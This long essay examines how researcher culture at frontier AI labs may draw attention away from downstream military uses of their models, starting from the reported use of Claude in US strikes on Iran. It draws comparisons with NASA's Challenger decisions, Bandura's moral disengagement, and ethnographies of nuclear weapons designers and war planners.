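# How researcher culture at AI labs shapes attention to the uses of their work

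## The question, the terms and the kinds of evidence

Frontier labs are the handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their researchers make the models better at reasoning, writing code or reading images. Downstream uses are what customers, governments and others then do with the models. A lab's researcher culture is the set of habits, words, stories and shared occasions that newcomers learn and pass on. For example, a newcomer might notice that colleagues talk about test scores at lunch and never about customers. Such a culture can draw researchers' attention towards downstream uses or away from them. Social scientists have studied this process among weapons designers and rocket engineers since the 1980s, much more closely than anyone has yet studied it in AI.

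A hypothetical researcher at Anthropic spent the winter of 2025–26 making Claude, the company's model, better at drawing conclusions from long, messy documents. On 28 February 2026 the United States began striking Iran, and US Central Command used Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that runs Claude among other AI tools. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the platform uses these tools to generate targets, rank them by strategic importance and help pair weapons with them. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab on the first day. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," Amodei answered. *Anthropic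 CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) adds that frontier companies in general have little oversight of the tools they send into combat.

If the chief executive does not know, the researcher who worked on long documents presumably does not know either. But the researcher could easily have known that the company sold to the US military, and could have guessed much of the rest in an afternoon. We therefore need to find out what people in that position knew and what made that knowledge easy or hard to think about.

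Attention also differs from objection. Amodei told Bloomberg that he supported making the US military more effective because strength deters wars. A researcher who has thought about targeting for a month and come to the same view has paid attention, whether or not one agrees with the view. Counting only protest as evidence of attention would miss that researcher.

### Words for what happens at work

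A ritual is a repeated shared event that marks membership and gives the work meaning beyond its practical purpose. In the best-known example, *Nuclear Rites* (Gusterson, 1996) found that nuclear tests at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California served both as experiments and as initiations for weapons scientists.

A euphemism puts a mild or abstract word in place of one that names the harm. News reports on Maven contain an example. The Next Web writes that Claude helps to generate targets, while Manson and Chang write of "so-called points of interest", a phrase also used for sights on a tourist map. The phrase may well have an exact meaning for the officers who use it (perhaps a place that nobody has yet approved for attack), but it can be exact and still be soothing.

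Technical framing means describing a problem by what specialists can measure or solve, which leaves other consequences out of view. For example, a team might report how accurately its model finds vehicles in aerial photographs without mentioning what happens to the people in them. The work requires some framing of this kind, so finding it in a lab is weak evidence about how the lab's culture shapes attention to uses. It would be stronger evidence if nobody there ever described the work in other terms.

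Normalization is the process by which a practice that once seemed troubling comes to seem routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

### How NASA got used to a warning

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that the official inquiry seemed to show "amoral, calculating managers" who knew the danger and launched anyway.

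In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she had been looking for a case of misconduct by an organisation, and NASA seemed to fit. In the thirteenth month of the project, she picked the three most controversial rule violations for close study and discovered that NASA's own rules allowed what the managers had done. Her hypothesis "went into the trash can". Her new hypothesis was that people inside NASA had seen nothing deviant in their decisions, and she came to describe the accident as "mistake, not misconduct".

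When an O-ring came back damaged, engineers studied the damage and made a fix. The next flight returned with less damage or none, which persuaded them that they understood the problem. Some damage was so odd that it looked like a one-off, while other damage recurred so often that it began to look like predicted behavior. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* how each safe landing strengthened a shared belief that the flaw was no threat, and flying with it slowly became normal.

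Two features of the organisation kept that belief in place. The first was what Vaughan calls a culture of production, in which cost and schedule counted alongside engineering. NASA would halt flights for a plain danger such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to examine an ambiguous one thoroughly. The second was structural secrecy. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, so four tiers of review ratified the judgement that the flaw was acceptable. The term does not refer to deliberate concealment, and everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings.

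In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of growing comfortable with foam that broke off the fuel tank. By then the managers responsible for the 1986 Challenger decisions had moved or retired, which is a fairly strong reason to distrust explanations based on the character of particular people.

Everyone at NASA wanted the shuttle to come back, and when it did not, nobody disputed that something had gone wrong. AI labs are different because people disagree about whether a lab that sells to an army has done anything wrong. So when "normalization" describes a lab, it can only mean that people there stopped being troubled, and they may have been right to stop.

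### How people stop minding, and what they do if they don't

Vaughan's engineers did not believe that they were endangering anyone. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura instead considers people who do things that their own standards condemn. He argues that moral standards restrain people only when something activates them, and that people can avoid activating them in many ways. They can redescribe the act by giving it a worthy purpose or a softer name, or by comparing it with something worse. They can minimize their own part in it because an authority took responsibility or because many others took part. They can avoid learning about the consequences or play them down. They can also regard the victims as subhuman or blame them for what happened.

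Some of this rests on experiments. In one from 1975, Bandura and two colleagues let volunteers punish other people's poor performance with electric shocks, which nobody actually received. The volunteers punished more harshly when a group shared responsibility than when each was individually responsible, and more harshly still when the experimenters had also described the other people in animal terms. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, fewer people kept obeying as the victim's suffering became easier to see and hear. Giving shocks in a laboratory is very different from developing software, but AI researchers are also far removed from the people their models might harm.

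Bandura's passage on the division of labour is the most useful for AI. It argues that when work is divided into routine pieces that each look harmless, people's attention shifts from the morality of the activity to the details and efficiency of their own piece. A prison guard who had taken part in 126 executions by gas explained, "I wasn't the executioner," having only ever strapped down the legs.

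Bandura also discusses Terpil, an American arms dealer who avoided learning what customers did with the goods and said, "I don't ever want to know that." Amodei's answer about Minab may not be equivalent, because he says Anthropic has no access, whereas Terpil could have asked and preferred not to. The two kinds of ignorance look alike from outside. To tell them apart, we would need to find out whether a company ever asked and what it would have lost by insisting.

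One weakness of Bandura's list is that "a worthy purpose" covers good reasons as well as bad excuses. In most workplaces, people share an account of why the work does more good than harm, and Amodei's argument from deterrence could serve as one. Bandura's theory can explain why such an account is comforting, but it cannot show that the account is false. Bandura does point out that the account is likely to go wrong when people weigh the harm they do against the harm an adversary might do later, because they are guessing at the adversary's harm and often want a particular answer.

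Researchers who remain concerned about how their work is used can leave the lab or try to change it from within. The economist Albert Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, calls these options "exit" and "voice". AI researchers have tried both, but exit weakens voice, because someone who has resigned can no longer argue in meetings. If a lab's critics keep leaving, the people who remain will sound more unanimous every year, even if none of them has changed their mind.

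### Four explanations of inattention

If researchers at a lab give little thought to how their work will be used, there are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

They may have learned it at work. Newcomers may arrive with questions about customers, find that colleagues joke or change the subject, and after a year ask about other things. If this is right, a person should talk differently after two years in the job than on arrival, and people with similar backgrounds should come to talk differently from one another after joining labs with different habits. The journal American Affairs describes the major labs as having "sharply different internal cultures", so it should be possible to compare them.

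Alternatively, the labs may never have had many objectors. People who dislike military work may not apply, and those who come to dislike it after joining may soon leave. If so, new employees' attitudes should already differ from those of people outside the labs, and the views of those who stay should hardly change. Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers the AI community in San Francisco, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about a friend in a doctoral programme at Berkeley. The friend said that about half the cohort had decided to graduate early for jobs at AI labs and had chosen their dissertation research with those jobs in mind. This is one friend's impression of one cohort, but if it is at all typical, the sorting begins years before anyone joins a lab.

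Pay and competition could keep staff silent without changing their beliefs. Sun reports a widespread fear that people who own no share of frontier AI will have no economic leverage in future, which makes a job with equity very hard to refuse or put at risk. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) list research funding, high salaries, travel and status among the things that AI researchers gain from their place in an arms race. The two researchers want colleagues to refuse military work, and they do not measure how much any of these rewards matters. If this explanation is right, staff may be well aware of how their work is used. Evidence for it would be people who speak up only once their shares are safe, or a company that drops a restriction soon after a rival does.

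Finally, the work may be so divided that nobody sees the use or could stop it. Maven makes this look plausible. The Anthropic researcher improved the reading of documents, Palantir built the platform, an officer approved the target, and the military kept the details. If this division alone explains the inattention, staff should react quickly when a leak or a news story shows them a use, and employees who handle government contracts should pay more attention to uses than those who train models. If staff read the story and don't react, the division of labour cannot be the main cause.

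All four can be true at once. Vaughan found something like three of them at NASA, where engineers learned to accept the flaw, the schedule rewarded them for accepting it, and the layers of review hid how serious it was. Learning is also hard to tell from selection. If a survey finds that veterans are calmer than newcomers, the veterans may have learned to worry less, or the worried ones may have left. Separating the two would require following the same people for years, including those who quit.

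### What the evidence can and cannot show

Long fieldwork comes closest to that. An anthropologist who stays for a year or more hears what people tell one another as well as what they tell visitors, and can watch a newcomer change. But one observer sees only one place, usually with its permission, and may grow fond of the people there.

No one appears to have published fieldwork of this kind from inside a frontier lab. The nearest thing is probably Sun's series of hour-long conversations with researchers from the labs, some of them friends and some strangers, about their broad views of AI. The most common position she heard was that the harms are real but the benefits, such as an end to disease, are worth them. She also heard a good deal of determinism, which she sums up as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." Her account is valuable and offers about the best candidate for a justification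 shared across several labs. But the conversations were off the record, so readers have only her summary. She also asked mainly about jobs and the future of society, rather than what a particular customer did with a particular model.

There are many interviews of a more formal kind. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews five years of empirical research on how companies try to handle the harms of their systems. People who agree to talk to a researcher about responsible AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are. They are also easy to identify. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study, describes employers, job titles and technologies only in general terms because its field is so small that details could reveal who the participants are. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents readers from connecting anyone's doubts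 with a particular lab or use.

Surveys reach far more people and put the same question to each, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. A question about military uses also makes respondents think about military uses, so a survey can measure opinion quite well and still provide almost no evidence of how often people think about the subject on a working day.

Memoirs cover years, but their writers know how the story ended and usually have a reputation to protect. Executives who give interviews usually have a reputation to protect too. A resignation letter is dated, so it records what someone was willing to say when they left. But people who resign differ from those who stay, may have a new employer or start-up to consider, and may still owe their old employer confidentiality. Many others leave without writing anything.

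Confidentiality shapes all of this evidence. Staff who cannot speak on the record either say nothing or leak. Leaked messages are valuable because the people who wrote them did not expect outsiders to read them, but the leaker chooses which ones to release and leaves out the dull ones. Outsiders also misread them. Vaughan had far better material than any leak, with more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, because a presidential commission had the power to demand records. The commission had the same papers and still mistook ordinary procedure for rule-breaking, because it did not understand the language NASA's managers used. Nobody has opened an AI lab's files on that scale, and a reporter with a few screenshots is in a much worse position than the commission was.

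Together, these sources overrepresent people who object and people in charge. They contain very little about researchers who have mild doubts, mention them a couple of times and stay for years, though there may be a great many such researchers.

### Why weapons laboratories

Nuclear weapons work is a useful comparison because outsiders were able to spend long periods among the people doing it. Gusterson did fieldwork at Livermore, and Carol Cohn worked among the civilian specialists who planned for nuclear war. Their work describes in detail how these people talked, joked and dealt with doubt. Like AI labs, these settings combined absorbing technical problems, secrecy, a rival who might get ahead, and effects felt far from the office.

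The main objection to comparing AI labs with weapons labs is that a general model has many purposes, while a bomb has one. A warhead designer knows what the product is for and has to come to terms with it somehow. The researcher who taught Claude to read long documents can truthfully say that the work has also helped lawyers and students. Inattention that would count as avoidance at Livermore might, at an AI lab, reflect a fair sense of proportion about a small part of the business.

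The same difference can work in the other direction. No warhead designer could forget for long what a warhead does, so whatever kept people at ease in a weapons laboratory had to be fairly strong. A model has thousands of uses, and its makers can work on it without encountering any of them. Very little ritual or euphemism might be enough to keep one use out of mind, and a visitor who looked for the elaborate customs of a weapons laboratory could wrongly conclude that an AI lab had no customs with that effect.

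## Nuclear weapons designers at Livermore

In the early 1980s Hugh Gusterson worked in San Francisco for the nuclear freeze, a campaign to halt the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The campaign sent him to a high school to debate Tom Ramos, a weapons designer from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. To his surprise, he liked Ramos. *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002) quotes him as saying that people on the other side had until then been "very abstract to me". He was due to train at Stanford as an anthropologist of Africa, but he chose to study Livermore instead, a small town an hour east of San Francisco.

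Livermore and Los Alamos, in New Mexico, are the two American laboratories that design nuclear warheads. A third, Sandia, does the engineering that makes a nuclear explosive a usable weapon. Gusterson moved to Livermore in 1987 and did two and a half years of fieldwork, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). He had no security clearance, so the cafeteria was as far into the laboratory as he could go. A fellow student's father, who designed weapons, spent three hours telling Gusterson his life story, then gave him the names of five colleagues. They suggested others, and Gusterson soon had dozens of people to interview. He also shared houses with laboratory employees, went to church on Sundays, ran up a bar tab and played in the laboratory's baseball and basketball leagues.

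Gusterson found people through their friends, which favours those comfortable talking to an outsider, and he never watched anyone design or fire a weapon. But he heard how designers talked at home and after a game, when they had less reason to defend the laboratory. He also ends the book with fourteen pages of responses from nine of its subjects, including laboratory workers, local church leaders and anti-nuclear activists.

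Gusterson had expected to meet right-wing Republicans at Livermore. In a later talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he reports that more of the scientists he got to know were liberals than conservatives, and that about 70% were active Christians, mostly in mainstream churches. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or worked for civil rights. This does not fit the simplest selection explanation, that hawks went to Livermore and everyone else stayed away. A subtler version might fit, because physicists who could not bear the thought of nuclear weapons presumably never applied, and Gusterson would not have met them there.

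### How a physicist became a weapons scientist

When Gusterson asked people at Livermore why they had joined, they talked about lasers, supercomputers, teamwork and not having to wear a tie, and said little about politics. One called the laboratory "the ultimate toy shop". A university job would have meant writing grant proposals and fighting for tenure. A professor who had trained several future designers told Gusterson that the kinder, gentler students went to the weapons laboratories while the cut-throat ones became professors. One recruit had protested against the Vietnam War in graduate school and then found few openings for physicists. He reasoned that conventional weapons actually kill people, whereas designing nuclear weapons saves lives by strengthening deterrence. He may well have been sincere, but the argument also favoured one of the few jobs available.

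The newcomer next needed a Q clearance, the government's permission to see nuclear weapons secrets. Gusterson treats getting it as a rite of passage. The anthropologist Laura McNamara, who spent six years at Los Alamos, describes the stages there in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006). A recruit received a basic badge, spent a period in "exile" from the classified areas while federal investigators looked into their past, and was then allowed in. Recruits also learned that foreign enemies might want what they knew and that they carried some personal responsibility for the nation's safety, which makes it hard to think of the work as an ordinary physics job.

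Secrecy rules kept designers from discussing their projects with their families, and one wife found out what her husband did only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Wives called themselves "science widows" in the weeks before a big experiment. Security checks also led scientists to police themselves, for example by staying away from peace activists' meetings. Designers could still talk about right and wrong in general terms, but the rules made it awkward to do so with the people most likely to ask a naive question. The rules also made it harder to leave, because a designer might be unable to show another employer what they had done. *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* (MIT News, 1996) quotes Gusterson as saying, "They've really mortgaged their careers to American national defense."

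Dark humour was common among the designers. When Gusterson presented his research, a designer of hydrogen bombs turned up in a loincloth, carrying a goat's head with a rattle inside, and shook it every time he made a point. Gusterson took this as satire on an anthropologist who had come to study the natives. Through jokes like this, designers could acknowledge that their job looked strange to outsiders without having to discuss why.

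The laboratory also taught newcomers what to feel. It "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements", Gusterson writes in a passage that the disarmament organisation Los Alamos Study Group quotes. When he asked designers whether they had nightmares about nuclear war, they answered, "No, of course not." Their vocabulary helped them feel this way. In a 2008 interview with the physician and anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, Gusterson recalled that designers never called the thing they tested a bomb. They called it a "device" and spoke of it in terms of birth and babies. When he asked why, they said that people describe any creative process that way. Most designers mentioned what their weapons might do to people only in passing, and when they did discuss it, they tended to treat a human body as just another object that a blast wave would hit.

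Gusterson himself may be the best evidence that people can learn this calm. He arrived with bad dreams about nuclear war and told Dreifus that he absorbed the scientists' "sense of ease with the bomb". Neither pay nor selection can explain the change, because the laboratory didn't pay him and he had begun as an opponent. But the end of the Cold War during his research may also explain it, since many people who had never met a weapons designer stopped having nightmares about nuclear war at around the same time.

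### Weapons that nobody expected to use

The designers felt at ease because nearly all of them believed in deterrence. They argued that no government would start a major war if it expected nuclear retaliation, so the weapons existed in order never to be used. Gusterson made a point of asking designers whether anyone would ever use the weapons they were working on, and again the answer was "No, of course not." Several designers felt morally cleaner than people who made napalm or landmines. One was proud of having saved millions of lives by preventing a third world war.

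Each year without a nuclear war seemed to confirm this belief. Only a nuclear war could have refuted it, and few people would have survived one. The years of peace are evidence for the belief, but they are also what we would see if the superpowers had been lucky or had never wanted to fight. The belief also made it seem pointless to think about burned cities, since designers did not expect any. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton called this denial. It seems fairer to say that the designers had thought about whether the weapons should exist, decided that they should, and so felt no need to think about what would happen if they were wrong.

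Most of the designers did not know that the United States had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 to negotiate an end to the arms race, although the treaty was public. One told Gusterson that it had made no such promise, and Gusterson was so angry that he mailed the designer a photocopy of the treaty. Most designers also thought that Western countries were stable and rational enough to own nuclear weapons and that countries such as Iran and Iraq were not.

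The argument persisted after the Soviet Union collapsed. American and Russian designers began to visit each other in the 1990s, and Gusterson's *Re-Imagining Russian Nuclear Weapons Scientists* describes a man at Los Alamos who banged the table and exclaimed, "they're just like us!" A Livermore scientist concluded from these friendships that both sides had been right to build the weapons. He could also have concluded that the danger had been smaller than each side had believed.

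### The test as a ritual

Livermore produced nuclear tests, explosions that showed whether a warhead design worked, while factories elsewhere manufactured the warheads. The United States carried out more than a thousand tests, and by the late 1980s a single one could cost $50 million.

Designers competed for a place on the test schedule. They proposed ideas, such as ways to get more explosive power out of less plutonium, and review committees chose a few. Hundreds of people then joined the work, including machinists, chemists, geologists, crane operators and secretaries. The designer might spend 18 months preparing, working 70 or 80 hours a week towards the end, and some slept on cots in their offices. The team travelled to the Nevada desert, lowered the device down a deep shaft in a canister of instruments and filled in the hole. From the control room they saw only needles flickering on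 a screen, because a 1963 treaty had moved tests underground. The ground usually collapsed into a crater within a few hours. After a test, people described a letdown, as if something had gone out of their lives.

Gusterson interprets the tests as rituals as well as experiments. They initiated young designers, who served as apprentices until they got a test of their own and gained standing if it succeeded. A designer predicted how powerful the explosion would be, and after months of worry the prediction came true. Gusterson suggests that designers convinced themselves in this way, "at a deep unconscious level", that they controlled the weapons and not the reverse. Deterrence requires weapons that go off when someone wants them to and at no other time. Each test demonstrated that control on a small scale, so he calls it a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence.

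A nuclear test gave designers information about plutonium, but not about how a Soviet leader would behave in a crisis. If repeated success made deterrence feel dependable, designers had become confident about something their tests had not checked. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when safe landings persuaded them that they understood the O-rings.

A simpler explanation is that physicists like hard problems and expensive equipment, and that people who have worked for months towards a deadline are anxious before it and flat afterwards. Gusterson himself compares the experience to finishing a dissertation, and he conceded to Dreifus that "scientists just like to do experiments". A Los Alamos physicist explained a career in weapons by saying that stars and bombs are much alike, but "you don't get to design a star". The remark comes from *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990), by the political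 scientist Debra Rosenthal, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews.

Rosenthal interviewed staff at Los Alamos and Sandia and was unimpressed by talk of a special culture. Los Alamos Study Group's *Work Atmosphere* reprints extracts in which she reports that the designers' cardinal rule was "Don't Slip a Shot", meaning that nobody should fall far enough behind to delay a test. Every designer she asked said that their culture mattered, but none could define it beyond punctuality and responsible work habits, and she called it "a moral fiction". Colleagues outside the weapons groups thought the work dull, and one compared it to designing a new toothbrush.

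People are often bad at describing their own customs, so the designers' failure to answer Rosenthal proves less than she thought. Some of what Gusterson and McNamara saw also involved more than deadlines and physics. Former testers went camping at the Nevada site at weekends. Younger designers were wistful about explosions they had been born too late to set off. One senior designer at Los Alamos complained to McNamara that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had relied on the test, so "who certifies the experts" now? This is good evidence, from two laboratories, that tests initiated and ranked people. Gusterson also claims that tests sustained the belief in deterrence, but for this he relies on his own reading of what designers felt without knowing it. The best check on that claim came when the tests stopped.

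### After 1992

On 23 September 1992 a small group from Los Alamos carried out the last American nuclear test, Divider, under the Nevada desert. Congress had just passed a moratorium on testing, which the government later extended indefinitely. Los Alamos shrank from about 15,600 employees to fewer than 12,500 over the next few years. Designers spoke of having been thrown away, and one put a "Will work for food" sign on his office door.

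For years the laboratories had argued that nobody could trust ageing weapons without testing them. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, disagreed in a report for Congress, arguing that experienced designers could judge the old weapons and that factories could replace them with new copies as they wore out. Gusterson's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, from the Institute for Advanced Study, describes him as the one public dissenter within the laboratory. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited Kidder and two other physicists to debate the laboratories' directors in front of her, and by all accounts the directors did badly. On the second afternoon one director offered a deal in which the laboratories would keep the weapons reliable without tests if they received the same resources as before.

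The government agreed and paid for the world's most powerful laser, new X-ray machines and some of the fastest supercomputers, so that designers could simulate the explosions they could no longer set off. The budget started at $4.5 billion a year and later passed $8 billion. Within a decade, Gusterson writes, Livermore had built a staff consensus around a "180-degree shift in position". Much of the anxiety eased once the equipment was on its way, which is roughly what one would expect if it came from concerns about careers and physics.

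The belief in deterrence apparently did not weaken after testing ended, as it should have if tests had been keeping it alive. McNamara arrived at Los Alamos in 1997, and every weapons expert she met, including people who had joined after the last test, was committed to maintaining the deterrent. Some designers did find the new work dull, and one at Livermore likened it to "polishing turds". Defenders of the ritual reading can reply that the laboratories found substitutes for tests. At Los Alamos, designers set up a secret two-year course, with a thesis and an oral examination, in which veterans told stories of heroic successes and embarrassing failures. Such a course could well pass on a sense of membership. But if it can do that as well as a test, then tests were not essential, and the belief probably drew more strength from training, colleagues, money and the lack of a nuclear war.

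The end of testing also completed a long change in what designers saw and felt. *Nuclear technoaesthetics* (2004), by Joseph Masco, an anthropologist who did fieldwork at Los Alamos, compares how weapons scientists physically sensed the exploding bomb in successive periods. Until 1962 they could watch tests above ground and feel the heat. From 1963 to 1992 the explosions were underground. Now designers at Los Alamos can walk around inside a three-dimensional image of a nuclear explosion, an image Gusterson describes as pretty and psychedelic. They also use a kindly phrase, "geriatric care", for keeping old warheads in working order, according to *An Uncannily Good Read* (2014), a reader's account of Masco's book *The Nuclear Borderlands*.

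Gusterson warns that this abstraction could lead people to forget what the weapons do. That seems plausible, but seeing an explosion affected people differently. *Nuclear Rites* describes three scientists who had watched above-ground tests. One found the result "very spectacular" and had no regrets. Another was stunned and had misgivings from then on. The third crouched in terror, urinated in his trousers, and eventually stopped working on weapons. A former test engineer told McNamara in 1999 that he had seen a test send a ripple a hundred feet high across the desert. He wanted every world leader to watch a test so they would never forget what they were dealing with. He also missed testing, because it was "a powerful thing" to see a crater collapse.

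### Whether designers thought about ethics

Rosenthal wrote that at Los Alamos and Sandia the ethics of the work was "never a topic of conversation". Donald King, a laboratory administrator who resigned and joined the anti-nuclear movement, had the impression that most employees took the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and that they had never thought much about whether it was moral. Gusterson quotes both, but the people he describes had considered the question and decided that the work was right.

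One of Gusterson's interview findings largely reconciles these accounts. He asked everyone whether they had thought about the ethics of their work, and they repeatedly told him that he was lucky to have found them, because they had thought about it and their colleagues had not. They cannot all have been right about their colleagues. Gusterson concluded that people were thinking about ethics but that the laboratory "didn't create a space where they could talk about that collectively". Rosenthal and King could therefore be correct that nobody discussed morality, but King made the same mistake as the designers when he inferred from the silence that nobody thought about it.

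Rosenthal's own interviews also support this. In passages that the Los Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence* reprints, an engineer at Los Alamos recalls worrying at first because the work could kill people, then deciding that somebody had to do it and that she would do it properly. "That's probably a cop-out," she added. Asked whether the work conflicted with her Christian principles, she said no, but perhaps only because she didn't think about them very deeply. A young engineer at Sandia turned down what he called a dream job when he realised that the research would go into bombs. The supervisor agreed to forget having seen the application, so the laboratory treated a moral refusal as an ordinary staffing matter.

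Gusterson's evidence also has a weakness, because interviews can show that designers had a moral position but not how often they examined it. An intelligent person who has not considered the ethics of their job for ten years can still quickly produce the argument from deterrence when an anthropologist asks for it. Some designers may have last thought about the question before they took the job, a long career ago.

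Many employees were also unsure whether the question applied to them. Rosenthal asked three members of a small group at Sandia, who did the same shock-wave experiments, how much of their work concerned nuclear weapons. The technician thought three-quarters, a recent PhD guessed about 5%, and an older colleague refused to label basic research. A building maintenance supervisor at Los Alamos, who never saw a bomb, called himself a weapons worker because the laboratory could not run without him. One engineer said the man who delivered the mail was responsible too.

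The reviewer for MIT Technology Review, who had written a book about another nuclear weapons facility, complained that Gusterson refuses to judge whether the designers were right and falls back on talk of "competing regimes of truth". The complaint is reasonable, but Gusterson's restraint probably helped persuade people to talk to him, and he would have learned less about how the designers thought if he had set out to condemn them.

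### Designers who turned against the work

Theodore Taylor arrived at Los Alamos in 1949 and became one of its most gifted designers of small, efficient bombs. "It was fun, pure and simple," he told the historian Richard Rhodes (*Ted Taylor's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). His mother wrote to ask why he was working on something meant to kill as many people as possible, and he always replied that the bombs would abolish war. Nobody else challenged him. He remembered the president, Congress and the press as "all patting us all on the head".

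Taylor's case fits poorly with the idea that designers stay calm because they never see how their weapons would be used. In November 1950, on the day his second daughter was born, he was in a military intelligence office drawing circles on aerial photographs of Moscow to show how far the damage from a 500-kiloton bomb would reach. In an obituary reprinted by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he recalls being disappointed that no circle took in the whole city. He could see what the bomb was for, and he saw its limited reach as a shortcoming in the design. He also told Rhodes that in the 1950s the pressure for new weapons came mainly from the laboratories. Designers would think of something they could build, such as a bomb that burrowed 300 feet down before it exploded, then suggest a target for it "without giving it much thought", and soon the Air Force would want one.

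Taylor changed his mind within a few weeks in late 1965, at the Pentagon, where he had become deputy director of the agency responsible for nuclear weapons support. He learned that 36,000 nuclear weapons were scattered around the world, that the United States kept some of its own in places he had not known about, such as Turkey, and that the systems controlling them had faults. He heard officials tell Congress what he knew to be lies, and meanwhile the United States was bombing North Vietnam. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, and more than 25 years later Taylor wasn't sure of the order of events. But he had also left the place where clever people admired his bombs, and had begun to deal with the whole arsenal instead of one interesting device at a time.

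Taylor spoke up before he quit. At a closed Senate hearing in 1966, several officials said there was nothing to be alarmed about. Taylor, the last witness, then told the senators that nuclear explosions in space might send American missiles out of control. A colleague congratulated him, and his boss said he would not have invited Taylor if he had known what he would say, but nothing further happened. Taylor moved his family to Vienna without a secure income, worked on keeping plutonium away from terrorists, and later called for the abolition of all nuclear weapons.

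Kidder had more effect, although he asked for much less. He did not object to nuclear weapons themselves. He thought the country could keep them working without tests, and he said so in his colleagues' technical language. This made him valuable to politicians who wanted to end testing, because the laboratories' directors could not dismiss a veteran designer as ignorant of the physics. But an equally good report would probably have changed nothing in 1983. By the time of the meeting with O'Leary, the Cold War was over and the moratorium had already begun.

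## The language and damage calculations of nuclear war planners

Weapons designers could leave the choice of targets to others. In the United States, military officers chose the targets and calculated the damage, and civilian strategists developed theories of how to deter or fight a nuclear war. Both groups thought every working day about using the weapons, so distance from the consequences explains their calm less easily than it might explain the designers' calm at Livermore. Two American scholars studied how they stayed calm. Carol Cohn listened to the strategists talk, and Lynn Eden traced how the officers and their engineers calculated damage.

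### Learning to talk like a strategist

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes Cohn's time among "defense intellectuals", civilians who moved between government posts, universities and think tanks. In the summer of 1984, they lectured on nuclear weapons and arms control at a two-week course for 48 college teachers, ten of them women, including Cohn. She then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, argued with analysts and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. The paper divides the experience into four stages: listening to the language, learning to speak it, holding conversations in it, and feeling terror at how her own thinking had changed.

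She was a feminist opponent of the arms race and expected to dislike the men she met, but many of them turned out to be "unusually endowed with charm, humor, intelligence, concern, and decency". Gusterson had the same surprise at Livermore. Like him, she was left with a puzzle, because she could not blame the conversations on bad character.

The planners' conversations were full of mild words. For example, a "clean bomb" gets most of its energy from fusion rather than fission, so it releases proportionally less radiation and more blast. The term describes the radiation accurately, but it implies that killing people by blast is clean. In 1956 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, saw a "humanitarian aspect" in tests of hydrogen bombs a thousand times as powerful as those that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because the new bombs produced less fallout for their size.

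"Collateral damage" usually meant dead people. An analyst who had been reading the secret target list for at least twenty years told Cohn, wryly, "The Air Force doesn't target people, it targets shoe factories." This may have been literally true, since an army needs boots, but it leaves out the people who work in the factories or live near them.

A "surgically clean strike" was an attack on the enemy's missiles or command posts that would supposedly harm little else. This was false by the government's own figures. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment put the immediate deaths from such an attack at between 2 million and 20 million, a Defense Department study at 18.3 million, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency at 50 million.

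Warheads were "reentry vehicles", or RVs, the abbreviation Americans also use for recreational vehicles. Strategists still used the vocabulary of death when they discussed weapons. They spoke of "fratricide" when one warhead destroyed another from the same side, and of the "vulnerability" and "survivability" of missiles. Analysts were scornful of President Reagan's euphemism for the new MX missile, "the Peacekeeper", but they themselves called it a "damage limitation weapon".

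Cohn heard more sexual imagery than she had expected, and the article takes its title from it. Lecturers discussed "penetration aids", and a naval officer showing visitors round a submarine asked whether they would like to "pat the missile". She does not infer the men's motives from this imagery, since they had picked it up from a wider culture. She suggests instead that patting makes a missile seem small and harmless, like a pet. This is an interpretation, and someone could just as well pat a missile because its size makes them nervous.

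### Pleasure, standing and the questions that drop out

Cohn found the language fun to speak. Missiles launched from submarines were "slick'ems", and the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war was "kneecap". Few people believed that the president would reach the plane in time, or that its radios would still work. Cohn thought the mocking nickname allowed people to keep discussing the plane seriously. The designers' jokes at Livermore may have worked the same way.

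The course also made its students feel important. They were given luxurious rooms and a large fee for attending, and their lecturers recalled what they had told John Kennedy. Speaking the language made Cohn feel like one of a few insiders. It also gave her puzzles to solve, such as which verb went with which weapon, and these used up energy she had meant to spend on preventing war. Nuclear war frightened her less the more she used the language.

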